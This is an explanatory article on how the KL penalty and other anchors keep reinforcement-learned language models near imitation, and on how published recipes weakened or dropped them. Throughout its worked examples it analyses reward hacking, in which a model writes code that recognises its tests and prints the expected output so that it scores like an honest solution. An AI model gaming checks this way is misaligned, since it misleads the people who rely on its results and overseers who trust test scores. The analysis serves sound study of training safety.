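# Competitive pressure to loosen imitation constraints in frontier reinforcement learning

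## What is a behavioural anchor, and how does it hold a model near imitation?

A behavioural anchor is any training term or choice that keeps a large language model close to behaviour it learned by imitation while reinforcement learning (RL) pulls it away. A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Companies first train the model to imitate existing writing, then use RL to reward it for correct results.

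Companies can sell the reasoning ability that RL produces, and anchors can limit that ability, so companies have a commercial reason to loosen them. Whether they do, and what happens if they do, depends on how much of the model's behaviour an anchor holds in place. For the KL penalty, the most studied anchor, this can be derived exactly.

The recent anchor settings quoted here come from open-weight models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, publishes its training recipes in some detail. OpenAI published one in 2019, but the leading closed companies mostly keep their current recipes private.

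### Imitation, then reward

In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one). An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it won't reliably answer a question, because many questions in its training text go unanswered.

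Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same procedure to a smaller set of texts, selected for quality, that pair prompts with example answers. The model still learns by imitation, and it learns to produce answers like those examples.

Outcome RL does not use the example answers. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks the results, and the optimiser makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), final answers to mathematics problems were compared with known solutions, and a compiler ran code for programming problems against test cases. Apart from a rule about format, the reward did not constrain the reasoning that led to the answer.

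SFT supplies a target for every token, so any departure from the examples raises the training loss at once. Outcome RL scores only the final result, so a program that recognises its tests and prints the expected output earns the same full score as one that solves the problem. Printing the expected output in this way is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

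### The KL penalty

RL researchers call the model a policy: for each prompt, a probability distribution over outputs, written π. Before RL starts, the developer stores a copy of the model, the reference policy π_ref. Most often this is the instruction-tuned model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though an earlier RL checkpoint can also serve. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy:

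KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)], summed over all outputs y

The KL divergence of the current policy from the reference is the average, over outputs the current policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's current probability to its reference probability. It is zero when the policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If the current policy always produces one output, and the reference gave that output a probability of 0.01, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

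The average runs over the current policy's own outputs, so the divergence rises sharply when the policy writes things the reference policy would hardly ever write, but it registers only indirectly when the policy stops writing things the reference policy would have written. *ARMOR* (2026) traces a failure of the penalty to this asymmetry: a model can collapse onto a few "shortcut" behaviours with little penalty, provided the reference policy already contained them.

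The KL penalty deducts the divergence from the reward, with a weight β. Training then maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E[r(y)] is the average reward over the policy's outputs. A large β keeps the policy near the reference; β = 0 removes the penalty.

What policy would maximise this, if training could run to the end? The derivation is short, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets it out step by step. Fix one prompt. The probabilities π(y) must sum to 1, so add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

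r(y) − β · (log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every output. Exponentiate, and the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy under the penalty, π*, is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled to sum to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that no other policy is optimal. If Z is the rescaling constant, the objective for a policy π equals β · [log Z − KL(π‖π*)]. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so only π* reaches the maximum.

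Only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so β values from different recipes aren't directly comparable if the recipes scale rewards differently.

### A worked example

Take a programming task for which the reference policy gives probability 0.20 to an honest solution and 0.01 to a hack that fools the tests. The other 0.79 covers failed attempts, which earn nothing. Dividing the optimum for the hack by the optimum for the honest solution cancels the rescaling constant:

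π*(hack) / π*(honest) = 0.05 · exp[(r_hack − r_honest)/β]

If an honest solution and a hack earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and honest solutions stay 20 times as common as hacks, for any positive β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows this more generally: at the optimum, two outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy, and lowering β does not help the rarer one. In theory, this is a safeguard against hacks that only match the reward for honest work. Such hacks still become more common in absolute terms, because as training removes failed attempts, honest solutions rise towards 20/21 of all outputs and hacks rise from 1% towards 1/21, or nearly 5%.

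Now let the hack score slightly better. Perhaps the honest solution misses some edge cases and earns 0.6, while the hack passes everything and earns 1.0. The optimum then depends very sharply on β:

| β | Hack-to-honest ratio | Hack | Honest solution | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 5% | 43% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% | 27% | under 1% |
| 0.05 | 149 | 99.3% | 0.7% | close to 0% |

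The hack overtakes the honest solution once β falls below about 0.13. In general, a hack that starts out 20 times rarer than the honest solution overtakes it once its reward advantage exceeds β · log 20, or roughly 3β. On a scale where a full pass earns 1, that threshold is 0.12 at β = 0.04 and 0.003 at β = 0.001. The penalty in the top row of the table is strong enough to hold the hack down, but it also leaves half of all attempts failing, which is too many for any company to sell the model.

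Equal rewards also offer less protection than the 20-to-1 result suggests. Suppose both outputs earn 1. A policy that keeps the 20-to-1 mix then scores only about 3β higher under the objective than one that always produces the hack, which at β = 0.001 is again 0.003. The mix is still the optimum, but the objective is almost flat around it, so a noisy training run gets little signal to move towards it. Dymetman proves a general version of this for pass-or-fail rewards. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy with its failures filtered out, but the difference in score between it and other fully correct policies vanishes. At zero, a policy that always repeats one valid answer scores the same as one that keeps all the original variety. Dymetman also argues that real networks cannot represent the filtered policy exactly, and that under this limitation lowering β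 tends to push training towards a handful of valid outputs.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a checker that makes mistakes. Any positive β prevents total collapse onto the wrong behaviour, but the model can settle arbitrarily close to total collapse as β shrinks.

GX-Chen and colleagues find that the loss of variety depends mostly on the strength of the penalty and on how reward gaps compare with reference probabilities. This qualifies the diagnosis in *ARMOR*, which attributes the loss to the direction in which the penalty measures divergence. The table supports GX-Chen and colleagues' finding, since the direction is the same in every row.

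Training runs also stop well short of the optimum, so even a small β has some effect. It slightly weakens every push away from the reference policy, which slows drift, and a run of limited length may end before the hack takes over. But a small β barely constrains where training would end if it continued, which depends mostly on the reward gap.

### How the penalty began

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the first paper to apply RL from human feedback to language models, adjusted β during training. The model was a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Its reward came from a second network, a reward model, trained on human judgements of which text was better.

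They gave three reasons for the penalty. It preserved variety in the outputs. It also kept the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were valid, since the reward model had learned mainly from samples of the original language model. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because human raters judged only style and the penalty was there to keep the text coherent and on topic.

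The team found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments they set a target distance and let a controller adjust β to reach it. At each step the controller computed the relative error, (KL − target)/target, and limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplied β by 1 plus a tenth of the result, so β rose when the model had drifted past the target and fell when it was short of it, by at most 2% a step. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing. For summarisation the team used fixed values of β, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

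A distance budget of this kind is a much firmer anchor than a small fixed β, because the controller keeps increasing the penalty on drift until the drift stops. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that practitioners have since gone back to a small constant β, or dropped the penalty entirely in many reasoning recipes, and that a widely used open-source library deleted its controller in a rewrite.

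Outcome RL also removes one of the original reasons for the penalty. A learned reward model becomes less valid as the policy moves away from the starting model, but a program that checks answers does not, or at least not in the same way. How much protection against reward hacking is lost without the penalty is a separate, empirical question.

### GRPO, and where the penalty enters

Most open reasoning recipes are based on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's mean score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 out of 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25, each correct answer gets about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The optimiser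 then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer according to that adjusted score. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the value to subtract with an additional network about the same size as the policy. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves that network's memory and computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

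PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, as in the objective above. GRPO instead adds it to the loss, the quantity that the optimiser differentiates, as a term separate from the group scores. This difference in placement changes what the penalty does.

Nobody can sum over every possible output, so all these methods estimate the divergence from samples. Practitioners use three formulas for a sampled output:

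- k1 = log(π/π_ref)
- k2 = ½ · [log(π/π_ref)]²
- k3 = π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

k1 and k3 both give the true divergence when averaged over the policy's own samples, and k3 is usually less noisy. DeepSeek chose k3. But an accurate estimate of drift can still produce the wrong gradient for reducing it. The divergence is an average over outputs that the policy generates, so changing the parameters changes both the term being averaged and how likely each output is. Differentiating a sampled estimate captures only the change in the term.

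Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the consequences while at Meta. With k1 in the loss, the penalty's expected push is exactly zero. It adds noise and anchors nothing. With k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, the penalty does pull the policy towards the reference, but it does so by minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π), and training heads for a different optimum. In the worked example, with the hack earning 1.0, the honest solution 0.6 and β = 0.5, the intended penalty holds the hack to about a ninth of the honest solution's frequency. The reversed penalty, with the same β, lets the hack become one and a half times as common as the honest solution. (This treats a whole answer as a single choice; real implementations work token by token, which introduces further errors.)

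*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same defect in terms of the force that pulls an output back toward its reference probability. The correct force grows with log(π/π_ref). GRPO, which puts k3 in the loss, replaces it with 1 − π_ref/π, which can never exceed 1. The more likely an output has become, the further this force falls short. For a hack that has gone from 1% to 90%, the correct value is 4.5 and the GRPO value is 0.99. The force is too strong when an output has become rarer. If it is 100 times rarer than it was, the correct value is −4.6 and the GRPO value is −99.

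DeepSeek later reported the second of these problems itself. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, tokens that had become much less likely than under the reference policy received unbounded weight, which degraded samples and destabilised training. The company now corrects the estimate by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the sample.

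It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), from the Mila institute in Montreal and others, compared the options on two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The correct configuration, k1 in the reward, gave better results on the training task and on other tasks. Two of the faulty configurations led to instability or collapse, but GRPO's, which is also faulty, was stable. The faults had also spread into widely used public libraries. A published β is therefore only a rough guide to how strongly a recipe anchored its model, and a team that removes a faulty penalty may lose less anchoring than its paper suggests.

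### Other anchors, and a limit that is not one

The KL penalty is the only anchor with a tidy formula, but there are other ways to keep a model near imitation:

- SFT before RL. A model that starts RL from example answers begins with human-like habits, and those habits set the probabilities that rewards then multiply. DeepSeek skipped this stage for its experimental model R1-Zero, on the hypothesis that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". For the released R1 it restored the stage, with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning.
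- Human-written exemplars in later stages. A developer can return to imitation after RL has begun, or mix it in. R1 went through another round of SFT between its two RL stages, on a mixture of reasoning and general data, some of it the model's own filtered output. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, mixed ordinary pretraining text into RL itself, as Lambert recounts, to repair losses on standard language benchmarks.
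- Training choices that keep reasoning readable. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one line of reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance in return.

Even without an added anchor, RL on a model's own samples tends to settle on solutions close to the starting policy, among the many that would earn the same reward, according to research Lambert cites. This tendency has a similar effect to an anchor but is weaker, because it doesn't stop the model from moving to a distant solution that earns more.

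A sampler trust region limits how far a model drifts from the policy that generated the current batch of samples. It is easy to mistake for an anchor because both limit the divergence between two policies. PPO and GRPO both do this by clipping: once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set proportion, the algorithm stops rewarding further change in that direction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a filter that discards below-average answers when the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. These devices keep training stable when samples are slightly out of date, or when the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. They do not limit distance from the starting model. Even if an output's probability can grow by at most 20% a step, it can rise from 1% to 95% in 25 steps.

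Resetting the reference policy makes the KL penalty behave more like a trust region. During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, which divided the 10,400-step run into 26 stretches. Each replacement reset the measured drift to zero. If every stretch ran to its optimum, k stretches would multiply the original probabilities by exp(k·r/β), the same result as a single run with β divided by k. A recipe can therefore apply a KL penalty throughout training without setting a fixed limit on how far the model moves from the behaviour it first learned by imitation.

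## What have published training recipes done with the anchor?

Most developers that publish their recipes have stopped penalising a reasoning model for moving away from its starting point. DeepSeek still used a small KL penalty for R1 in January 2025. By the end of that year, teams in China, France and the United States had released reasoning models trained without one. Other anchors remain in use. Most developers still run SFT at some stage, and some now finish by training the model to match earlier versions of itself.

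All of this evidence comes from developers that publish their methods, most of which also release their models' weights. In the table, "none" under KL penalty means the training objective has no such term. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, writes its penalty weight as τ rather than β.

| Date | Developer and model | KL penalty | Reference policy | Other anchors | Reason given |
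|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | DeepSeek, DeepSeekMath | β = 0.04 | Replaced each round in the iterative version | SFT first | None |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek, R1-Zero and R1 | β = 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps | R1 only: SFT twice, language reward | Room to explore, balanced against stability |
| Jan 2025 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K1.5 | Weight τ, value unpublished | Replaced every iteration | SFT first | Follows an established optimisation method |
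| Mar 2025 | ByteDance and Tsinghua University, DAPO | None | None | None; RL starts from the pretrained model | A reasoning model has to move far from its start |
| Mar 2025 | StepFun and Tsinghua University, Open-Reasoner-Zero | None | None | None; RL starts from the pretrained model | Training was stable without it |
| May 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3 | Unpublished | Unpublished | SFT before and between RL stages | None |
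| May 2025 | Skywork AI, Skywork-OR1 | None | None | Starts from a model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | The penalty pulled the model back and scores stalled |
| June 2025 | Mistral, Magistral | None | None | Language reward | The model drifts anyway, and the stored copy costs compute |
| June 2025 | MiniMax, MiniMax-M1 | None | None | SFT first | Follows other recent recipes |
| July 2025 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | Weight τ, value unpublished | The previous policy | SFT first; imitation of selected samples during RL | Stable learning |
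| Nov 2025 | Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 3 | None | None | SFT and preference training first | Freer updates, with no harm observed |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek, V3.2 | Varies by domain | Kept; schedule unpublished | SFT on specialist models' outputs; language reward | A weak penalty or none can help in mathematics |
| Feb 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.5 | Weight τ, value unpublished | The previous policy | SFT first | None for the penalty |
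| Feb 2026 | Zhipu AI, GLM-5 | None in reasoning RL | None | SFT; human-written answers; distillation from earlier checkpoints | "to accelerate RL improvement" |
| June 2026 | Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 | None | None | Language reward; SFT to merge specialists | None |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | None, according to Lambert | None, according to Lambert | Unclear | Unclear |

### From a small penalty to none

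DeepSeek cut the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.04 for DeepSeekMath to 0.001 for R1, eleven months later. These two values are easier to compare than most because GRPO normalized rewards by their standard deviation within each group both times, which removes the scale of the reward. The comparison suggests that DeepSeek weakened the penalty about fortyfold.

Replacing the reference during training weakened the anchor further. If each of R1-Zero's 26 stretches had run to its optimum, the result would have matched a single run with a β of about 0.00004. The real run must have stopped well short of that, but the calculation shows that the published β of 0.001 is a poor guide to where training was heading. DeepSeek's explanation was that a model trained for thousands of steps needs room to explore, and that moving the reference along with the model provides this room while keeping training stable.

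DeepSeek corrected the faulty estimate of the penalty in V3.2, but it also advised that the right strength depends on the domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results. It did not publish the strengths it chose for other domains, so it is unclear whether it anchors ordinary conversation more firmly than mathematics.

Later recipes relied on an argument from DAPO. The paper argues that a penalty on distance from the initial model makes sense in RL from human feedback, where the aim is to adjust the model's behaviour without moving it far. But a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began, so DAPO concludes that the penalty is unnecessary in that setting.

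This is a good argument against a tight penalty, but a weaker argument that having no penalty does no harm. A model may need to change how it solves problems, but that doesn't mean everything else about it should be free to change too. This difference was hard to see in DAPO's setting, because its team trained a pretrained model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a simple program could check. The model had no conversational behaviour to preserve and little opportunity to fool the checker. Developers of general-purpose models later borrowed from DAPO's recipe, although it was designed for that narrow case. GLM-5 was trained with the same clipping limits as DAPO, 0.2 below and 0.28 above, and Microsoft adopted DAPO's token-level loss.

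The other teams of 2025 gave reasons for dropping the penalty that are hard to reconcile. Mistral, the French developer of Magistral, found that the model diverged substantially even with the penalty, so storing a copy of the reference wasn't worth the compute. Skywork AI, a Chinese developer, found that a penalty with β at 0.001 pulled the model back towards the reference until its scores stopped improving. Removing the penalty changes little if Mistral's finding holds generally, but it matters a good deal if Skywork's does, because the penalty was then keeping the model close to the reference. The teams used different setups and neither ran the other's, so the published record doesn't settle which finding applies to a large commercial model.

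### What Moonshot's recipes contain

Two expert sources disagree about whether the Kimi recipes use a reference policy. Lambert tells students that the recipes from K2 to K3 have "no KL penalty and no reference policy at all". *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies K1.5 and K2 as algorithms that reset the reference policy at every iteration. Most of this disagreement can be resolved by checking the formulas.

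For K1.5, Moonshot took the model at the start of each iteration, π_i, as the reference, and set out to maximise

E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π‖π_i)

This is the standard penalised objective, and its optimum has the familiar form π*(y) ∝ π_i(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). Moonshot did not climb towards that optimum in the usual way. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

τ · log[π*(y)/π_i(y)] = r(y) − τ · log Z

At the optimum, then, the change in an output's log-probability, multiplied by τ, equals its reward minus a baseline that is the same for every output. Moonshot replaced the baseline with the mean reward of the sampled answers, r̄, and trained the model to shrink the squared difference between the two sides:

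[r(y) − r̄ − τ · log(π(y)/π_i(y))]²

Suppose half the sampled answers are correct, so r̄ is 0.5, and τ is also 0.5. The target log-change for a correct answer is then 1, which would make it about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start of the iteration. For a wrong answer it is −1, which would make it about 2.7 times less likely. After the update, the new model becomes π_i and the calculation starts again.

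K2 uses the same loss, with the previous policy in the denominator. Huang and colleagues show that using the mean reward as the baseline adds a pull towards that previous policy, so updates stay closer to it than the objective alone implies.

For K2.5, Moonshot changed the algorithm but kept such a term. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the objective rewards above-average answers and subtracts τ · [log(π/π_old)]² for each token, where π_old is the policy that generated the samples. It also sets the gradient to zero for any token whose log-ratio falls outside an interval [α, β]. (This β is unrelated to the weight on a KL penalty.) Unlike PPO's clipping, this mask works the same way whether an answer scored above or below average. Moonshot found it "essential for maintaining training stability" in long tasks with many tool calls.

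Lambert is right that K2 and K2.5 have no penalty for leaving the starting model and no stored copy of that model to measure from. But "no reference policy at all" is too strong, since both losses penalize distance from a previous policy. Huang and colleagues describe the mathematics correctly, but that previous policy is also the one that generated the samples, so the penalty acts as a trust region around the sampler and does not anchor the model to its starting behaviour.

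*Kimi K3* (2026) presents a 2.8-trillion-parameter model trained with RL on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. It is less clear whether K3 uses a KL penalty. The evidence that it doesn't is Lambert's lecture, but his wording is loose for K2 and K2.5, so K3 may well retain a similar term.

The more important anchor in K2 was an imitation loss that Moonshot added during RL, using a set of hand-selected, high-quality examples. It was meant to stop the model from forgetting those examples and from overfitting to the RL tasks. Because the examples stay fixed as the model changes, this loss restrains behaviour in a way that τ cannot, at least on the subjects the examples cover.

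### Why a moving reference is not a fixed anchor

A penalty measured from the previous policy limits how far the model moves in one iteration, but not how far it moves in total. Moonshot's version resets the reference policy at every iteration, while R1-Zero reset it every 400 steps, so the starting probabilities have less and less influence.

The programming task from the previous section shows how quickly this happens. With a fixed reference and a penalty weight of 0.5, the hack settled at about a ninth of the honest solution's frequency. If training keeps that weight but replaces the reference after each round, the hack's 0.4 reward advantage multiplies the ratio of hacks to honest solutions by exp(0.8), or about 2.2, every round. The hack overtakes the honest solution in the fourth round. By the tenth, it is 149 times as common, the same ratio a single run with β = 0.05 would have reached.

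Why would anyone want a penalty that can be outrun like this? Huang and colleagues' answer is that it makes learning easier. They define a model's coverage by the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best-scoring answer, and they show that ordinary RL can destroy coverage even while the average reward rises. A small example shows how. Suppose the model produces the best answer (reward 1) 10% of the time, a nearly-as-good answer (reward 0.9) 70% of the time, and failures (reward 0) the other 20%. The average reward is 0.73. A basic policy-gradient step changes each answer's score in the network in proportion to its probability times its reward above the average:

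- best answer: 0.10 × 0.27 = +0.027
- nearly-as-good answer: 0.70 × 0.17 = +0.119
- failures: 0.20 × −0.73 = −0.146

An answer's probability rises only if its score rises by more than the average across the model's outputs, which here is about +0.057. The best answer has the highest reward, but its score rises by less than that because the score of a more common answer is rising faster, so the model becomes less likely to produce the best answer.

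Huang and colleagues construct a case where the base model needs at most six attempts, on average, to find a best answer. They prove that REINFORCE, the simple algorithm from which PPO and GRPO derive, makes that answer exponentially rare before training recovers. The result holds with exact gradients, with or without a KL penalty towards the base model. A fixed penalty doesn't help because it has to be weak for the model to improve much, and a weak penalty has little effect until the answer is already very rare. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001, an answer must become e¹⁰⁰ times rarer than in the base model for the penalty to offset a reward difference of 0.1.

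Moving the reference removes that trade-off. Each round can use a strong penalty, which keeps the model close to a policy that still finds good answers, and the small gains add up. With exact solutions at every round, the reward after t rounds falls short of the maximum by at most τ · log C / t, where C is the base model's average number of attempts. For C = 6 and τ = 1, the model is within 0.01 of the maximum after 180 rounds. With a fixed reference and the same penalty weight, it could stay far from the maximum however long it trained.

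The proofs cover simplified models that adjust weights over fixed features and choose a whole answer at once. The collapse example was also constructed, so it shows that collapse can happen but not how often. Developers don't follow the theory closely either, and many take only one to four gradient steps per batch and use no KL penalty. Still, the theory offers a technical reason to let the reference move. NVIDIA's ProRL team had already reported a similar problem in practice, where a penalty to a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss.

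This guarantee is the wrong one for behavioural anchoring because it preserves the model's access to the highest-scoring answers, even when those answers are hacks. Huang and colleagues fairly describe the reference as something that anchors optimisation, since it keeps each step manageable but doesn't keep the model near the behaviour it learned by imitation.

### GLM-5 drops one anchor and adds two

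GLM-5 is a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and Tsinghua University. *GLM-5* (2026) gives the most direct published reason for removing the KL penalty. It also describes two new anchors used later in training.

Zhipu ran SFT, then RL in three stages, first for reasoning, then for agentic tasks such as coding and search, and finally for general use. The reasoning stage used pass-or-fail rewards on mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools. Zhipu based the algorithm on GRPO and on IcePop, a technique for handling small mismatches between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. Zhipu removed IcePop's original KL term "to accelerate RL improvement".

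Zhipu removed the term that measured distance from imitation but kept the mask from IcePop, which guards against numerical error. Training ignores any token whose probabilities in the two programs differ by more than a factor of two. Zhipu calls this factor β, which could mislead anyone searching recipes for a KL coefficient. Like Kimi's interval, the mask compares two versions of the current model and does not involve the starting model.

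Zhipu reintroduced human writing in the general stage, using answers written by human experts as "stylistic and qualitative anchors", because models optimised purely on model-written text tend to become verbose and formulaic. It doesn't report how many of these answers it used or how heavily it weighted them. Their stated purpose is to make the prose sound natural, and the stage also rewards factual accuracy, empathy and instruction-following. The anchors keep the model's conversational style close to human writing, but nothing in the description suggests that they restrain how it reasons through a mathematics problem or whether it games a coding test.

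On-policy distillation closes the process. Training for one objective after another had eroded abilities from earlier stages, so Zhipu used the final checkpoints of those stages as teachers. The model writes an answer to a prompt from a teacher's own RL training set, and the teacher's probabilities supply the learning signal for each token:

log[π_teacher(token) / π(token)]

If the teacher gives a token probability 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.1, the signal is log 5, or about +1.6, and training makes the token more likely. With the numbers reversed, the signal is −1.6. This signal is the only reward at this stage. Zhipu computes it directly from the two models' probabilities, so it needs only one answer per prompt instead of the group of 32 it used for reasoning.

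The average of that signal over the model's own outputs is the negative KL divergence from the teacher. Apart from the approximation of working token by token, the last stage of GLM-5's training therefore uses only a KL penalty, with the teacher replacing the reference policy. Zhipu dropped the original KL penalty when the penalty slowed the growth of reasoning, then ended training with a stronger constraint of the same kind.

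The teacher determines what this anchors the model to. A teacher from the SFT stage would pull the model back towards imitation, while one that has just finished reasoning RL would preserve whatever that stage produced, including bad habits. Zhipu says it aims to recover skills from the SFT, reasoning RL and general RL stages, and the prompts come from RL training sets, so most of the pull is probably towards behaviour learned from reward.

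Other developers have adopted distillation from several teachers, which they use to combine separately trained reasoning abilities in one large model. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) cites work from Xiaomi as one example. NVIDIA used the method alongside SFT and RL for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters.

### Microsoft starts without SFT

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a recipe that starts with fewer anchors than GLM-5's. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any token. Microsoft built it without training on outputs from other companies' models, on the principle that capabilities "should be learned, not inherited". RL began from a checkpoint that had not been trained on any examples of step-by-step reasoning, with only a prompt asking the model to think before answering. The objective is a version of GRPO with no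 KL term, and Microsoft does not comment on the omission.

The remaining limits are meant to keep training stable. Microsoft clips each token's probability ratio when training MAI-Thinking-1, but more loosely than GLM-5 does. GLM-5's clipping stops rewarding an increase once a token is 1.28 times as likely as when the sample was drawn. MAI-Thinking-1's limit starts at 2.5 and can rise to 5. A controller adjusts the limit within that range to hold the variety of the model's outputs at a target level. When variety falls too low, it raises the limit so that the probability of unusual tokens can increase faster.

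Microsoft's controller loosens a constraint when the model becomes too predictable, however far it has moved from its starting point. This is almost the reverse of the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, which tightened a constraint when the model moved too far.

Two other features look more like anchors. A language reward discourages foreign words in the reasoning, though Microsoft's stated reason is that language mixing coincided with unstable training. Microsoft also uses what it calls self-distillation, in which it collects successful answers from an RL run, fine-tunes the pre-RL checkpoint on about a million of them, and resumes RL from the result. This began partly as a way to recover from crashed runs, because it let Microsoft discard a damaged model's weights but keep its progress.

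Self-distillation resets the weights to those of a model trained on human text, but that model then learns to imitate examples produced through RL. The reset lets Microsoft AI filter out answers that show reward hacking before the next run learns from them. Microsoft AI warns against using much larger sets of examples, which risk constraining the model so tightly that it has little room to explore. The developer tunes the amount of imitation to help the next round of RL.

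An SFT entry in the table can therefore refer to quite different kinds of training data. Moonshot built K2.5's fine-tuning set from answers written by K2, K2 Thinking and in-house expert models, along with human annotation. Zhipu used specialist models trained by RL to improve part of GLM-5's set. Microsoft trained three specialists by RL, one for science and mathematics, one for agentic coding, and one for helpfulness and safety, then merged them by fine-tuning a single model on their outputs. All of this is imitation, but the models increasingly imitate the output of earlier RL. GLM-5's expert-written answers stand out partly because such answers are now unusual.

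### What the recipes leave out

Even a fully published recipe is more likely to include settings than results. A β of zero shows that the developer did not penalise drift, but not how much drift occurred. Lambert shows the log of a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β at zero, in which the software still measured divergence from the reference. Over about a million training attempts, the divergence rose and then fluctuated, and Lambert regards the curve as healthy. A flagship model trained for longer, on harder tasks, might behave quite differently.

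The larger gap is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose whether they train their current models with a KL penalty or, if they do, what value of β they use. Moonshot itself places K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the openly documented models are not at the frontier.

The closed labs may have moved in the same direction. They face the same difficulty with fixed references, their researchers read the same papers, and Microsoft's recipe shows that a large American company can train a competitive model with no KL term. But a company with hundreds of millions of users has more to lose from strange behaviour than a research team working on a mathematics benchmark. It may rely on anchors that no open developer has described, or apply a penalty only in some domains, as DeepSeek advises. It may also need a penalty less because it has better graders and monitors.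 Open recipes show which choices are workable and what drawbacks they had for the teams that made them, but they are weak evidence of what the leading closed labs have chosen.

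## How much performance does loosening the anchor buy?

Removing the KL penalty seems to raise accuracy by a few points at most, and the gain can fade or reverse as training continues. In two published studies that give scores for matched runs with and without the penalty, the effect of removing it on the main score ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Other researchers compared training curves, and some found that a run without the penalty soon stopped learning.

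Universities, the Allen Institute for AI, and companies including NVIDIA and Amazon ran the experiments on open-weight models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. None of the experiments comes from a leading closed lab.

### What removal gained

Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) report the fullest set of matched scores in *Self-Aligned Reward*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model from Alibaba, for 500 steps on mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. Its average before RL was 41.48.

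They tried three rewards, each with β at 0.001 and at zero. The first rewarded only correct answers, and the second added a bonus for short ones. The third added their own "self-aligned" reward, which is high when the model assigns its answer a much higher probability with the question than without it. This favours concise answers that use the question's details.

| Reward | β | Average accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
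|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.001 | 53.37 | 763 |
| Correctness only | 0 | 53.97 | 779 |
| Correctness and brevity | 0.001 | 52.64 | 572 |
| Correctness and brevity | 0 | 52.82 | 634 |
| Correctness and self-aligned | 0.001 | 54.13 | 602 |
| Correctness and self-aligned | 0 | 53.31 | 560 |

With correctness as the only reward, RL added 11.9 points with the penalty in place, and removing the penalty added another 0.6. About two-thirds of the 0.6 came from one benchmark of grade-school problems with altered numbers, and accuracy on competition problems fell slightly. Across the three rewards, the changes from removing the penalty were +0.60, +0.18 and −0.82 points, which average to about zero.

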